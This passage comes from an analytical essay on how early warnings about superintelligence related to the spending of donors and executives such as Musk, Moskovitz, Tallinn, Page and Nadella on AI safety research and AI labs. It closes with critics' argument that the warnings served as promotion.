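The defence works best if a careful laboratory takes the place of a careless one. DeepMind may have done that in 2010, when hardly anyone else was trying to build AGI, but that also meant it had no careless rival close behind. In 2015, OpenAI's founders added a second serious laboratory to a field whose leader already employed people who worried about safety. To justify this, they had to believe that DeepMind was one of the bad alternatives. Musk plainly did, but more because of Page and Hassabis than because of anything in Bostrom's book.

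## Donations and investments that followed

In January 2015, eleven months before he helped announce OpenAI, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. He later gave nearly four times as much to OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Dustin Moskovitz also funded both safety research and a company that builds AI. Altman had once wanted Moskovitz to be one of five people overseeing the first general AI.

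A payment is better evidence of commitment than a tweet or a signature on an open letter, because it costs the donor something. It is much weaker evidence of what the donor believes, since someone who fears AI and someone who wants to beat Google can make the same payment. A gift also makes less difference if the recipient would have found the money elsewhere.

### Musk's $10 million for safety research

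Musk made his gift to the Future of Life Institute shortly after its conference in Puerto Rico. According to CSER (2015), the Cambridge research centre that he advised, most of the money was for technical work on AI and the rest for subjects such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes Musk's reason for the gift. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," Musk said, adding that he agreed with them. He did not mention *Superintelligence*, which he had recommended five months earlier. The institute had organised the researchers' open letter, so it had an interest in crediting the letter with the gift. Musk also wanted ordinary academics to apply for the money, and they were more likely to respond to their colleagues' opinions than to a philosopher's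 book about extinction.

Nearly 300 teams applied. On 1 July the institute announced 37 projects, which would share about $7 million over up to three years. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) put the largest grant at $1.5 million, which leaves an average of about $150,000 for each of the others. The projects included:

- three on how AI systems could learn what people want by watching what they do
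- one at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values
- one by Thomas Dietterich, on how a learning system could notice that it faces an unfamiliar situation
- one on making AI systems explain their decisions
- one on keeping AI-driven weapons under human control
- one on managing the economic effects of AI
- a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for research on AI policy

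Only some of this work concerned superintelligence. Someone who had never heard of Bostrom could have had good reasons to fund research on weapons or on explaining a computer's decisions.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Malay Mail (2015) that "so far all the investments have been about making the systems more intelligent". He was exaggerating, since Thiel and others had given money to Yudkowsky's institute years before. Musk's programme was new because it invited mainstream academics to apply.

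### What the grants added

The Open Philanthropy Project, which advises Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna on their giving, added $1,186,000 to the programme. The project was then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains the decision in unusual detail.

Musk had limited the first round to $6 million, to be spent at $2 million a year for three years, so the institute could not spend it all if it chose projects that lasted only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications with help from Dario Amodei and decided that the institute would have to reject good ones. They thought Musk's programme was very unlikely to have paid for the extra projects without their grant, but that some of those projects were fairly likely to have found money elsewhere.

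No similar estimate exists for Musk's gift. GiveWell called the programme the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety, so most applicants probably had few other sources of funding. Musk's $10 million therefore probably paid for much research that nobody else would have funded that year.

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the projects but found deep learning somewhat under-represented, even though it was the technique behind the recent progress that had impressed Altman. The organisers had told finalists that proposals below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps because a grant that small was not worth the effort. Open Philanthropy did not expect to know with confidence whether the research was succeeding, because the main benefit would be the long-term growth of the field.

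Bill Gates had publicly praised the programme but did not contribute to this round. GiveWell names Musk as the only funder besides Open Philanthropy.

### Moskovitz's giving and reading

By late 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna had given away more than $4 billion, including over $600 million that year (Coacci, 2025, *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*). Most of the money had nothing to do with AI. In 2023 Moskovitz told the podcast host Ferriss that work against malaria had probably received more of the grant money than any other cause.

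Open Philanthropy named AI risk as a priority in March 2015, eight months after Bostrom's book came out. In 2016 it gave $5.5 million to help start Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, then its largest grant in the field (*More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*). In March 2017 it gave Bostrom's institute just under $2 million (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute*, 2017), and that October it gave Yudkowsky's institute $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*).

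The staff who recommended these grants knew the warnings well. By August 2015 they included Luke Muehlhauser, who had run Yudkowsky's institute, and Nick Beckstead, a research associate at Bostrom's. It is much less clear what Moskovitz himself had read. He and Ferriss discussed *The Beginning of Infinity*, by the physicist David Deutsch, at length, and Moskovitz took from it the lesson that people can solve any problem if the laws of physics allow it. Ferriss's show notes list a 2023 article by Yudkowsky but none of the warnings from 2013 to 2015. The notes also link to a separate list of Moskovitz's book recommendations, so the omission is weak evidence that he had not read Bostrom.

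In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, Moskovitz said he had invested in AI since 2012, through Vicarious. Around the same time, he and Tuna began giving alongside effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The effective altruists cared greatly about AI risk, but Moskovitz's early opinion was "That's sci-fi". He assumed that developers would keep a powerful AI off the internet and switch it off if anything went wrong.

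Moskovitz was dismissing the danger when he invested in a company that aimed to build general AI. He says he changed his mind after he wrote down what he thought AI could not do and found that he was wrong. By his account, the technology's progress convinced him more than any book did.

### OpenAI's billion dollars

When the founders announced OpenAI in December 2015, they said that its backers had committed $1 billion and that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk pressed for the larger figure and wrote, in an email that OpenAI published, that he would cover "whatever anyone else doesn't provide".

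The charity received about 13% of that sum. TechStory, citing the news site TechCrunch's study of tax filings, reports that the charity received $133.2 million from its founding to the end of 2021. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this total, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

Musk tweeted in March 2023 that he had donated about $100 million (Fortune, 2023), but two months later he told CNBC that his share was "on the order of $50 million", according to the Tribune. The Tribune also noted that TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million. Some gifts are hard to trace because they went through intermediaries. In 2016, while the IRS was still considering OpenAI's application for charitable status, Musk's foundation reportedly gave $10 million to another charity, which passed the money on.

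At the 2026 trial, Musk settled on $38 million as the amount he had given OpenAI and called himself "a fool" for giving it, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. He conceded that he had talked of giving far more but said he had lost faith in the mission, according to The Verge's *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). He argued that his reputation was also a contribution, until the judge told him to answer the question.

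The sum is still large enough to show that Musk was serious, but it is harder to say whether fear of AI or of Google's control of it motivated him more. He stopped his quarterly donations in 2017, during the dispute over who would run the planned company. Altman testified that OpenAI was then "running the org on a shoestring", as The Verge reported in *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. Reid Hoffman paid for salaries and operations in the meantime. Musk's support evidently depended on how the others ran the laboratory and perhaps on whether he controlled it. That is consistent with wanting power, but also with sincerely believing that OpenAI would lose to Google even with more money.

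The other donors had various reasons to give. OpenAI's announcement named Amazon, the Indian technology company Infosys, Peter Thiel, the Y Combinator partner Jessica Livingston, and Y Combinator's research charity, YC Research, although YC Research ultimately gave nothing. The Verge's list of major donors also includes Gabe Newell of Valve and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. Amazon sold cloud computing, so it had a commercial reason to support a laboratory that needed enormous amounts of computing power. Altman lent OpenAI $3.75 million and later forgave the debt. He had read Bostrom, but as a co-founder he also wanted his own organisation to survive.

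### Open Philanthropy buys a seat on the board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years. It also gave Bostrom's institute about $2 million that month. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists the OpenAI grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected OpenAI to do some good with its grant, but the case for making it depended on a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety. He planned to visit about once a week and encourage research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The foundation wanted a close relationship with an organisation that was trying to build very powerful AI, and thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified.

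Open Philanthropy based the size of the grant on an argument about timing. It thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on safety if "transformative" AI arrived within twenty years. It said its grants would matter most if AI arrived that soon, but did not predict that it would. A donor can spend heavily to prepare for an early arrival while thinking a later one more likely.

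Moskovitz told Stratechery that even at the time of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, he thought such systems would never scale. By then, his money had been supporting OpenAI for about two years on the chance that powerful AI was near. The size of the grant is therefore better evidence of the staff's judgment than of his.

Open Philanthropy had also read one of the essays critical of OpenAI, Scott Alexander's "Should AI Be Open?", which is among the sources for its decision. It agreed that distributing AI widely might be dangerous. The essay gave it a reason for concern about OpenAI's strategy, so it offered money in exchange for influence over that strategy. By 2017 it thought OpenAI had moved closer to its own view.

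That same year, Ben Hoffman, a former research analyst at GiveWell, argued that OpenAI made DeepMind less careful. Open Philanthropy did not discuss that danger in its summary, although it warned that its full reasoning would be too difficult to set out. It did disclose that Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties may have made the foundation trust OpenAI more than an outsider would have.

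OpenAI first asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy offered general support instead, so OpenAI could also spend the grant on making its systems more capable.

### Tallinn, Moskovitz and Anthropic

Tallinn became concerned about AI five years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he was sceptical until March 2009, when he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. By the time the book appeared, he had accepted its main idea, invested early in DeepMind because of it, and joined the company's board.

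Tallinn told Semafor he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". If a company will attract investors anyway, he would rather own part of it than leave it all to people who ignore the danger. He also donated to research, and Fortune (2020) lists Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes among the recipients.

Fortune also calls Tallinn an early backer of OpenAI. Semafor, which interviewed him, reports that he offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met Amodei regularly, but never funded the organization. Semafor's account is more specific, and The Verge's list of major donors does not include him.

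When Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, Tallinn contacted him immediately. According to the EA Forum entry on the company, Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021 and included Moskovitz and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Tallinn saw that a laboratory devoted to safety might still make AI more dangerous by adding a competitor. "This is proliferation," he told Semafor. He wanted a board member who shared his worries and suggested Muehlhauser.

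Tallinn has since argued that Anthropic's founders could have raised the same amount from ordinary investors. This is plausible, because well-known AI researchers had little trouble finding money by 2021. If so, his money did not speed up AI, but its benefit was limited to the influence he gained and the profits he could later spend on safety. In 2023, after Anthropic and others declined to sign a call for a six-month pause, he said his plan to steer the companies had failed. He now wanted governments to limit the computing power developers could use to train a model.

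Moskovitz has not given as clear a reason for his investment in Anthropic. He told Stratechery that he attends its board meetings as an observer, and that people who fund such laboratories often discuss whether they are helping to create dangerous abilities. He said he did not "feel super resolved" about it. His remarks show that he has thought about the risk, but not that he invested because of it.

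### Comparing safety and building

| Donor or investor | Year | Sum | Recipient | Stated reason | Documented reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2015 | $10 million | Future of Life Institute | Leading researchers agreed that AI safety mattered | Recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014 |
| Open Philanthropy, for Moskovitz and Tuna | 2015 | $1.2 million | Future of Life Institute | Good proposals would have gone unfunded | Staff knew the literature; nothing found for Moskovitz |
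| Open Philanthropy | 2016–2017 | $11.2 million | Russell's, Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes | To reduce risks from advanced AI | As above |
| Musk | From 2016 | $38 million | OpenAI | To create a charitable counterweight to Google | *Superintelligence*; received Alexander's essay in January 2016 |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | $30 million | OpenAI | A board seat and influence over safety | Cited Alexander's essay |
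| Altman | By 2021 | $3.75 million | OpenAI | None found | Recommended *Superintelligence* in early 2015 |
| Tallinn | 2021 | Part of $124 million | Anthropic | To displace investors who did not care about safety | Persuaded by Yudkowsky in 2009; thanked by Bostrom in 2014 |
| Moskovitz | 2021 | Part of $124 million | Anthropic | None found | No work from 2013–2015 found |

The gifts to the Future of Life Institute and the three research institutes come to about $22.4 million. Musk, Open Philanthropy and Altman together gave OpenAI about $71.8 million, which brings the total to $94.2 million. The share that went to building AI is 76% if OpenAI is classified as building AI, and zero if it is classified as safety.

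OpenAI did both safety research and building, so its funding can't be counted entirely as either. These donors spent $94.2 million, of which $71.8 million went to OpenAI and the other $22.4 million to safety. Assuming OpenAI's money was split in proportion to its work, the donors spent more on safety than on building only if more than about 34% of that work was safety research. For Musk alone, who gave $10 million to the institute and $38 million to OpenAI, the threshold is about 37%.

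Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art, so *s*, the share of its effort spent on safety, was below one half. It was probably also below one third, because Open Philanthropy, OpenAI's largest safety-minded donor, would have had reason to publicize a share that high, and its summary mentions no such figure. The founders might have rejected the division between safety and other work, because they believed that building AI themselves was a way of making it safe.

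These totals exclude Anthropic because the investors' individual shares are not public. Counting the full $124 million investment as money for building AI would raise that category to about 90% of the total, but it would include money from Schmidt and others as well as from Tallinn and Moskovitz. If Tallinn is right that other investors would have put in the money without him, his investment did not increase the total spent on building AI.

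The comparison also depends on which years it covers. A grant programme that Tallinn helps to finance gave away about $41 million in 2024, more than Musk's entire contribution to OpenAI. Ending the comparison in 2017 would exclude that money and most of Open Philanthropy's later spending on AI safety.

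## Comparing executives who read the books with those who did not

Google bought DeepMind about five months before *Superintelligence* came out. By the time the book appeared, Facebook and Baidu had also hired leading researchers to run AI laboratories. There is no record of Larry Page, Mark Zuckerberg or Robin Li, who headed these companies, recommending Bostrom's book or any of the other warnings. Their decisions therefore help show, as the cases of Musk and Altman alone cannot, whether rich executives would have funded advanced AI without the warnings.

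The table sorts the main figures by whether they publicly recommended one of the works and whether they put large sums into advanced AI. The sums include company money and, in Altman's case, money he raised for OpenAI.

| | Put large sums into advanced AI | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended a warning | Elon Musk, Sam Altman | Bill Gates |
| No known recommendation | Larry Page (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Facebook), Robin Li (Baidu), Satya Nadella (Microsoft) from 2019 | Satya Nadella before 2019, and most other executives |

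Some executives invested without reading the warnings (bottom left box), while Gates read them and could afford to invest but did not. Reading was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for investment, though it may still have made investment more likely.

The rows do not quite separate readers from non-readers. Page had talked with Musk for hours about AI safety, and Li was interviewing Gates when Gates praised Bostrom's book. Page and Li both knew about the worry, and either may have read the book without saying so publicly.

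### Google's purchase of DeepMind

Google confirmed the purchase in late January 2014 but did not give a price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), a report by the news agency AFP, put the price at between $400 million and $500 million. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, gives $650 million and describes a bidding war between Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's founders. Either sum was large for a company that had a single-page website and, as the reviewer remarks, had not yet done anything of note.

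*Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) relayed a report that Google was largely buying talent and that Page had led the deal himself. A company with Google's money had a commercial reason to buy a team of good AI researchers. Page's interest seems to have been more than commercial, since by Isaacson's account he had already told Musk that machines surpassing people would be the next stage of evolution. He agreed with the writers on risk that this could happen, but did not share their fear.

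Of the four warnings, only Barrat's book was out by then, and nothing connects Page with it.

Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for years, played an indirect part by helping DeepMind's founders find their first investor. Without him, Google might have had no DeepMind to buy, although it could have hired many of the same researchers individually.

Concern about danger also affected the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google. Efrati (2014) reported the purchase and the new ethics board in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. According to *Book review*, Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for such a board. The board may not have achieved much, since it was probably the safety council that Musk dismissed as worthless.

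### Zuckerberg's argument with Musk

After losing DeepMind, Zuckerberg still had his own laboratory, led since December 2013 by the neural network researcher Yann LeCun. In 2014, Musk told him directly why he thought AI was dangerous. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reports that Zuckerberg thought Musk was being alarmist and invited him to dinner at his Palo Alto home on 19 November 2014. LeCun, another of the laboratory's top researchers, and two other Facebook executives joined them.

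The Facebook group tried to convince Musk that he was wrong. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," he told them, according to LeCun. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the evening in detail, and LeCun was on Facebook's side of the argument, so Musk may have made a better case than this one sentence suggests. Zuckerberg listened for an evening to Musk, one of Bostrom's best-known readers, and kept investing in AI without adopting Musk's fears.

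A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask which top AI researchers could work on self-driving cars at Tesla. This was not necessarily inconsistent, since he had written that November that narrow AI was not what worried him. But he was now competing with the companies he had warned about for the same kind of researchers.

The disagreement became public in July 2017. In a live video, Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible". He said he was "really optimistic" about AI and did not understand people who tried to "drum up these doomsday scenarios". He thought panic so early in AI's development could threaten benefits such as self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited."

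Zuckerberg argued mostly about what people would lose by worrying. He did not explain how people would control a superintelligence or why a takeoff would be slow, so he left Bostrom's main claims unanswered. He may have thought they were too remote to need an answer. Hassabis told Metz that he found both men's views extreme, and that people should use the present calm to prepare for when things become serious "in the decades to come".

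### Li and Ng at Baidu

Baidu hired Andrew Ng as chief scientist in May 2014, two months before Bostrom's book came out. Ng is well known for comparing fear of evil AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, and an unnamed researcher made the same comparison when speaking to Khatchadourian. The point is that people have not even landed on Mars, so nobody can do useful work on the problem yet. Ng could believe this and still want Baidu to spend heavily on AI, because better speech recognition and search would pay for themselves long before anyone built a superintelligence.

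Ng, who made fun of the danger, had also influenced Altman, one of the executives who recommended the book. Altman had based much of his early optimism about AGI on Ng's theory of how the brain learns.

National ambition is enough to explain Li's plan for a state-backed "China Brain", without any influence from Bostrom, and Gates did not try to talk him out of it. According to Wan, Gates said it was "fantastic" that China was paying for more basic research. He warned only that governments must be careful how they involve themselves in innovation. He gave the example of a Japanese project of 1982, which he said had failed to choose the right way forward because it "picked some very specific goals and approaches". This was advice on how to run a national AI project well, and it would not have discouraged a listener who wanted to build advanced AI.

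### Microsoft's change of mind in 2019

Microsoft decided to pay for advanced AI after several years of hesitation, according to its internal emails. On 12 December 2015, just after OpenAI's launch, Nadella noticed Amazon's cloud business among the donors and asked his team, "Did we get called to participate?" GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, found the message among more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits that Musk's side had selected to support the claims in his lawsuit.

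Microsoft persuaded OpenAI to switch from Amazon the next year. According to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026), OpenAI paid $10 million for $60 million worth of computing. In an internal presentation, Microsoft anticipated a "halo effect" for its cloud business.

In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft for much more computing, which would cost about $300 million at list prices, to train a system that could beat the best human teams at the video game *Dota 2*. Nadella told colleagues that, judging by what Musk was telling everyone, he felt OpenAI was close to big breakthroughs in AGI. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and had not seen any immediate breakthrough. Microsoft turned the project down as too expensive, despite hearing that Musk, who had been warning the world about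 AGI, thought it was near.

The executives worried more about Amazon. Jason Zander wrote that his worst case was OpenAI leaving for Amazon and then producing "some big new innovation" to share with a competitor. Eric Horvitz suspected that OpenAI had chosen the game to show "how AI can crush humans", in support of Musk's warnings, but the demonstration did not frighten Microsoft into investing.

In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent Nadella and Gates an email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019). He admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of the leading laboratories while they were competing at games, but he changed his mind when they began using the same equipment for language. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers), even though Google had published the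 design. Google had already had the model for at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had a year to improve its products and move on to larger models.

The effects were showing in Google's products. On one measure of how well search engines answered questions, Google had just gained 10 percentage points, and Scott called the automatic sentence completion in Gmail "scarily good". He wrote that Microsoft was several years behind, and that he became "very, very worried" when he looked into the gap. Nadella forwarded the email to the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, telling her it explained why he wanted "to do this". The following month Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

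The email became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, as Confino reported in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (2024). In the readable parts, Scott describes the danger of falling behind Google and doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. Much of the email is still blacked out, so he may have given other reasons too. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had also come to think OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches.

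The public announcement alone might give the different impression that belief in AGI had persuaded Microsoft to invest. In it, Altman said AGI would be the most important technological development in human history, and Nadella echoed him and spoke of keeping safety at the centre.

Hood wrote that she doubted OpenAI's promised cap on its investors' returns was very constraining or very altruistic, since it was larger than 90% of public companies. Much the same was true of Bostrom's windfall clause.

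Three years later, when Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella still worried about competition, now from OpenAI itself as well as from the company that had prompted him to fund it. In an April 2022 email that GeekWire described in its trial coverage, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had used the young Microsoft's software in its personal computers, and Microsoft later outgrew IBM.

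### The three who recommended the book

Gates is the only person in the top right box, and he doesn't fit it well. He did not found an AGI company, and he never gave to OpenAI despite Musk's repeated requests. But Nadella testified, according to GeekWire, that Gates was clear in 2019 about "wanting us to just do our own", meaning that Microsoft should build its AI in-house instead of relying so much on OpenAI. So he disagreed with Nadella about how much Microsoft should depend on another company, and was not holding back because Bostrom had frightened him. His case shows that a rich man could recommend the book without feeling a need to start a laboratory, but it does not show that the book made him more cautious about building AI.

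Musk belongs in the left-hand column whatever he read, because he had already invested in DeepMind and Vicarious. The book could only have changed what he did next. Neuralink, one of his later companies, is easier to connect with fear of AI than OpenAI is. At a conference at Asilomar in January 2017, a moderator asked nine panelists in turn whether superintelligence was possible. The others all said yes, but Musk said "No", and the audience laughed because everybody knew he thought it both possible and dangerous. He later said that people needed a direct connection between their brains and their machines to live alongside superintelligence.

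Metz recounts that a few months later Musk unveiled Neuralink, a company with $100 million in backing that planned to make such connections. That is more than twice what Musk gave OpenAI, although Metz does not say how much of the $100 million was his own. Google and Facebook had competed to buy DeepMind, but they were not competing for companies like Neuralink, so rivalry is a weaker explanation here. Musk may still have had medical uses or profit in mind, and the idea of merging people with machines was circulating well before 2014.

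Altman is the only one of the three who clearly moved from one column to the other after the book appeared. But between early 2014 and the end of 2015, he also took over Y Combinator, which gave him far better access to money and engineers, and neural networks improved faster than he had expected. Either change could have made him more likely to start a laboratory even if he had never read *Superintelligence*.

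### Investment and press coverage after mid-2014

An effect too small to see in individual cases might still appear in total spending. ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank, reports that AI start-ups attracted about 3% of the world's venture capital in 2012 and 15% in 2016. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, about midway through this rise. If the share had grown at a constant rate, it would have been about 7% that year. A much lower figure would mean that growth sped up afterwards, but the 2012 and 2016 figures alone don't show whether it did. Even with yearly totals, it would be hard to separate the effect of the book, published in July, from that of DeepMind's sale in January.

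The sectors that received the money are more informative. OECD's *AI growth and governance* (2021) reports that venture capital for AI increased 20-fold between 2012 and 2020. Transport, chiefly self-driving vehicles, received less than $4 billion in 2014 and $18 billion in 2020. Funding for health care and biotechnology rose from less than $1 billion to almost $12 billion. Investors in self-driving cars or new drugs would have had much the same reasons to invest if nobody had written about superintelligence.

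Even complete yearly figures for private investment would miss most of the decisions in the table. Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) covers the years from 2013, but it leaves out publicly traded companies and firms' internal spending, so it excludes what Google, Facebook and Baidu spent on their own laboratories. OpenAI's first funding would not count either, because it came as donations. A single very large deal or a change in interest rates can also move a year's total, so a sharp increase in 2015 would be only weak evidence that the books had encouraged investors.

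*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) analysed 30 years of *New York Times* articles and found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009, well before Bostrom's book, and had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs had grown "in recent years", and hopes for AI in health care and education had also increased.

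The books may well have added to the growing worry about control, especially since newspapers covered what Musk and Gates said about it. But "recent years" is too vague to show whether that worry began growing before or after July 2014, and coverage in other newspapers may have differed. Allan Dafoe, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, told Metz in 2018 that people could now discuss the risks of AI without seeming "lost in science fiction". Metz thought Bostrom's book had an "outsize" effect on that discussion. There is better evidence that the warnings changed how people talked about AI than that they changed how much companies spent on it.

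### A few people who influenced one another

Two of the three executives who recommended the book later founded an AI laboratory. Suppose fifty other technology executives could have afforded one and five of them paid for one. The rates would be 67% and 10%. That difference would look like a strong effect, but the first rate would fall to 33% if Altman alone had not founded one.

The executives also chose whether to read the book. Someone fascinated by AI is more likely both to read about it and to invest in it, so readers would probably invest more often than non-readers even if the book had no effect. Journalists seldom write about executives who ignored both the book and the technology, so nobody knows how many people belong in the bottom right box.

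The companies also reacted to one another. Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Musk, who then started OpenAI with Altman. He testified in 2026 that there had been "no counterbalance" to Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In 2019 Scott named OpenAI and Google's two laboratories as the projects whose ambition had impressed him, and Microsoft paid OpenAI for help catching up with Google. If *Superintelligence* contributed to the founding of OpenAI, it also contributed indirectly to Microsoft's decision, whether or not Nadella read it.

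Microsoft might well have spent the money even if OpenAI had not existed. Google's lead in language models would still have worried Scott, and Gates wanted Microsoft to do the work itself. OpenAI's existence more clearly affected where the money went than whether Microsoft spent it.

Reading may therefore help explain why Musk and Altman founded a particular laboratory in 2015 and why they designed it as they did. Start-ups do not usually begin as charities or plan a rule for holding back technology that might endanger humanity. Musk testified that when the founders discussed adding a for-profit arm, the idea was to limit its profits and close it once they had "figured out" AGI. He had an interest in saying so, because it helped his lawsuit, but such a plan would make sense only to people who expected AGI and thought it unlike any other product. Reading is not needed to explain the general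 rise in AI spending, because Page, Zuckerberg and Li were already paying for AI research when Bostrom's book came out.

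## The argument that the warnings were promotion

Some critics of the AI industry focus less on what executives learned from the warnings than on what they gained by repeating them. Saying that a technology could end the world implies that it is immensely powerful, and powerful technology attracts money, staff and attention. On this view, Musk and Altman were advertising AI when they told people to fear it, regardless of where their own fear came from.

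### The critics' case

The journalist Brian Merchant gives the fullest version of this argument in *AI Generated Business* (2024), a report for the AI Now Institute. He points out that OpenAI launched without any plan for making money. It did have a story, and Musk knew the value of one. SpaceX would take humanity to other planets, Tesla would help save it from climate change, and OpenAI would save it from AI.

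OpenAI wrote in its December 2015 launch announcement that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and "equally hard to imagine" how much it could harm society if people built or used it incorrectly. Readers who believed AI could be that harmful had reason to believe it could be that beneficial too. The press eagerly repeated the story, with The Verge announcing in a headline a non-profit "to Stop AI from Ruining the World". Merchant finds it remarkable how little anyone questioned the founders' motives.

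In a November 2015 email, Musk asked for an announcement of OpenAI that would appeal more to the general public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed". He wanted a longer version for recruiting. Merchant thinks OpenAI was probably a way for Musk to hold back Google and for Altman to get close to Musk and his rich allies.

Merchant writes that many of the people involved clearly believe in the risks, but he calls this "immaterial" because the risks "serve marketing purposes regardless". Managers who hope to save on wages will want a product that might be all-powerful, and a company known for worrying about the danger can present itself as the only safe supplier.

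Companies can also discuss the risk of extinction comfortably. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that this risk does not threaten "current business models or investor returns". If people can control superintelligence, the company keeps its profits, and if they can't, humanity dies out and profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, the company can look responsible by funding safety research and avoid answering for the harm its products do now.

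The promotion argument fits Musk's tweets of 2014, in which he asked only that people be careful. It fits Altman's posts of early 2015 less well, because he asked for regulation that would have slowed a laboratory's work and cost it money, although he did not yet have a laboratory.

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, extended the charge to people with nothing to sell. In 2021 he introduced the term "criti-hype", which *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, defines as criticism that depends on hype about a technology and adds to it. The paper's example is emotion AI, software that is supposed to read people's feelings. Early drafts of a ban in the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, a worry that presupposes the software works. Campaigners then shifted the discussion to the harm the software was actually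 doing. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, the page for a podcast about Vinsel's idea, describes the claim that a technology could ruin us all as "what people tell you when they're selling something".

By Vinsel's reasoning, Bostrom could have helped sell AI while trying to make people more careful with it. *Superintelligence* fits only half of the definition, though. It may have fed excitement about AI, but it did not rely on that excitement, because Bostrom built on Good's 1965 argument rather than on any company's claims. The publicity for Barrat's book fits better because it mentioned how much companies were spending on AI.

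*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of how such promises could attract money for so long. Ordinary hype is short-lived, because a company that promises insulin has to produce insulin and will struggle to recover if it fails. A promise to transform civilisation at some unknown date is almost impossible to check, so investors can go on believing it. Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence might take ten years or a hundred fits this theory well, because nothing in his lifetime was likely to refute it. The theory is a poor fit for Musk's warning of November 2014, which gave a deadline of ten years at most.

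The critics' case combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- The executives did not believe the warnings they repeated.
- They believed the warnings but also gained from repeating them.
- The warnings made AI look more valuable, whatever the executives believed or intended.

### Whether the executives believed the warnings

The crudest form of the charge is that AI executives invented the danger to sell their products. Katja Grace, who has studied AI risk for many years, had heard this so often that she wrote down what she remembered in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* (2026). Her account begins in 2008, when she tried to contact Yudkowsky to ask why he thought people should spend their lives worrying about AI. The next year she stayed with people who shared his concern, and she counted about twenty of them in the southern part of the San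 Francisco Bay Area. DeepMind was founded later, in 2010, and OpenAI in 2015.

Grace is relying on her own memories, but *Forbes* reporting on the 2009 Singularity Summit, which she attended, gives them some support. She has shown that the executives did not invent the fear, though they could still have adopted it cynically. One of her readers thought it obvious that nobody had invented AI risk as hype, but could not immediately deny that somebody was using it that way.

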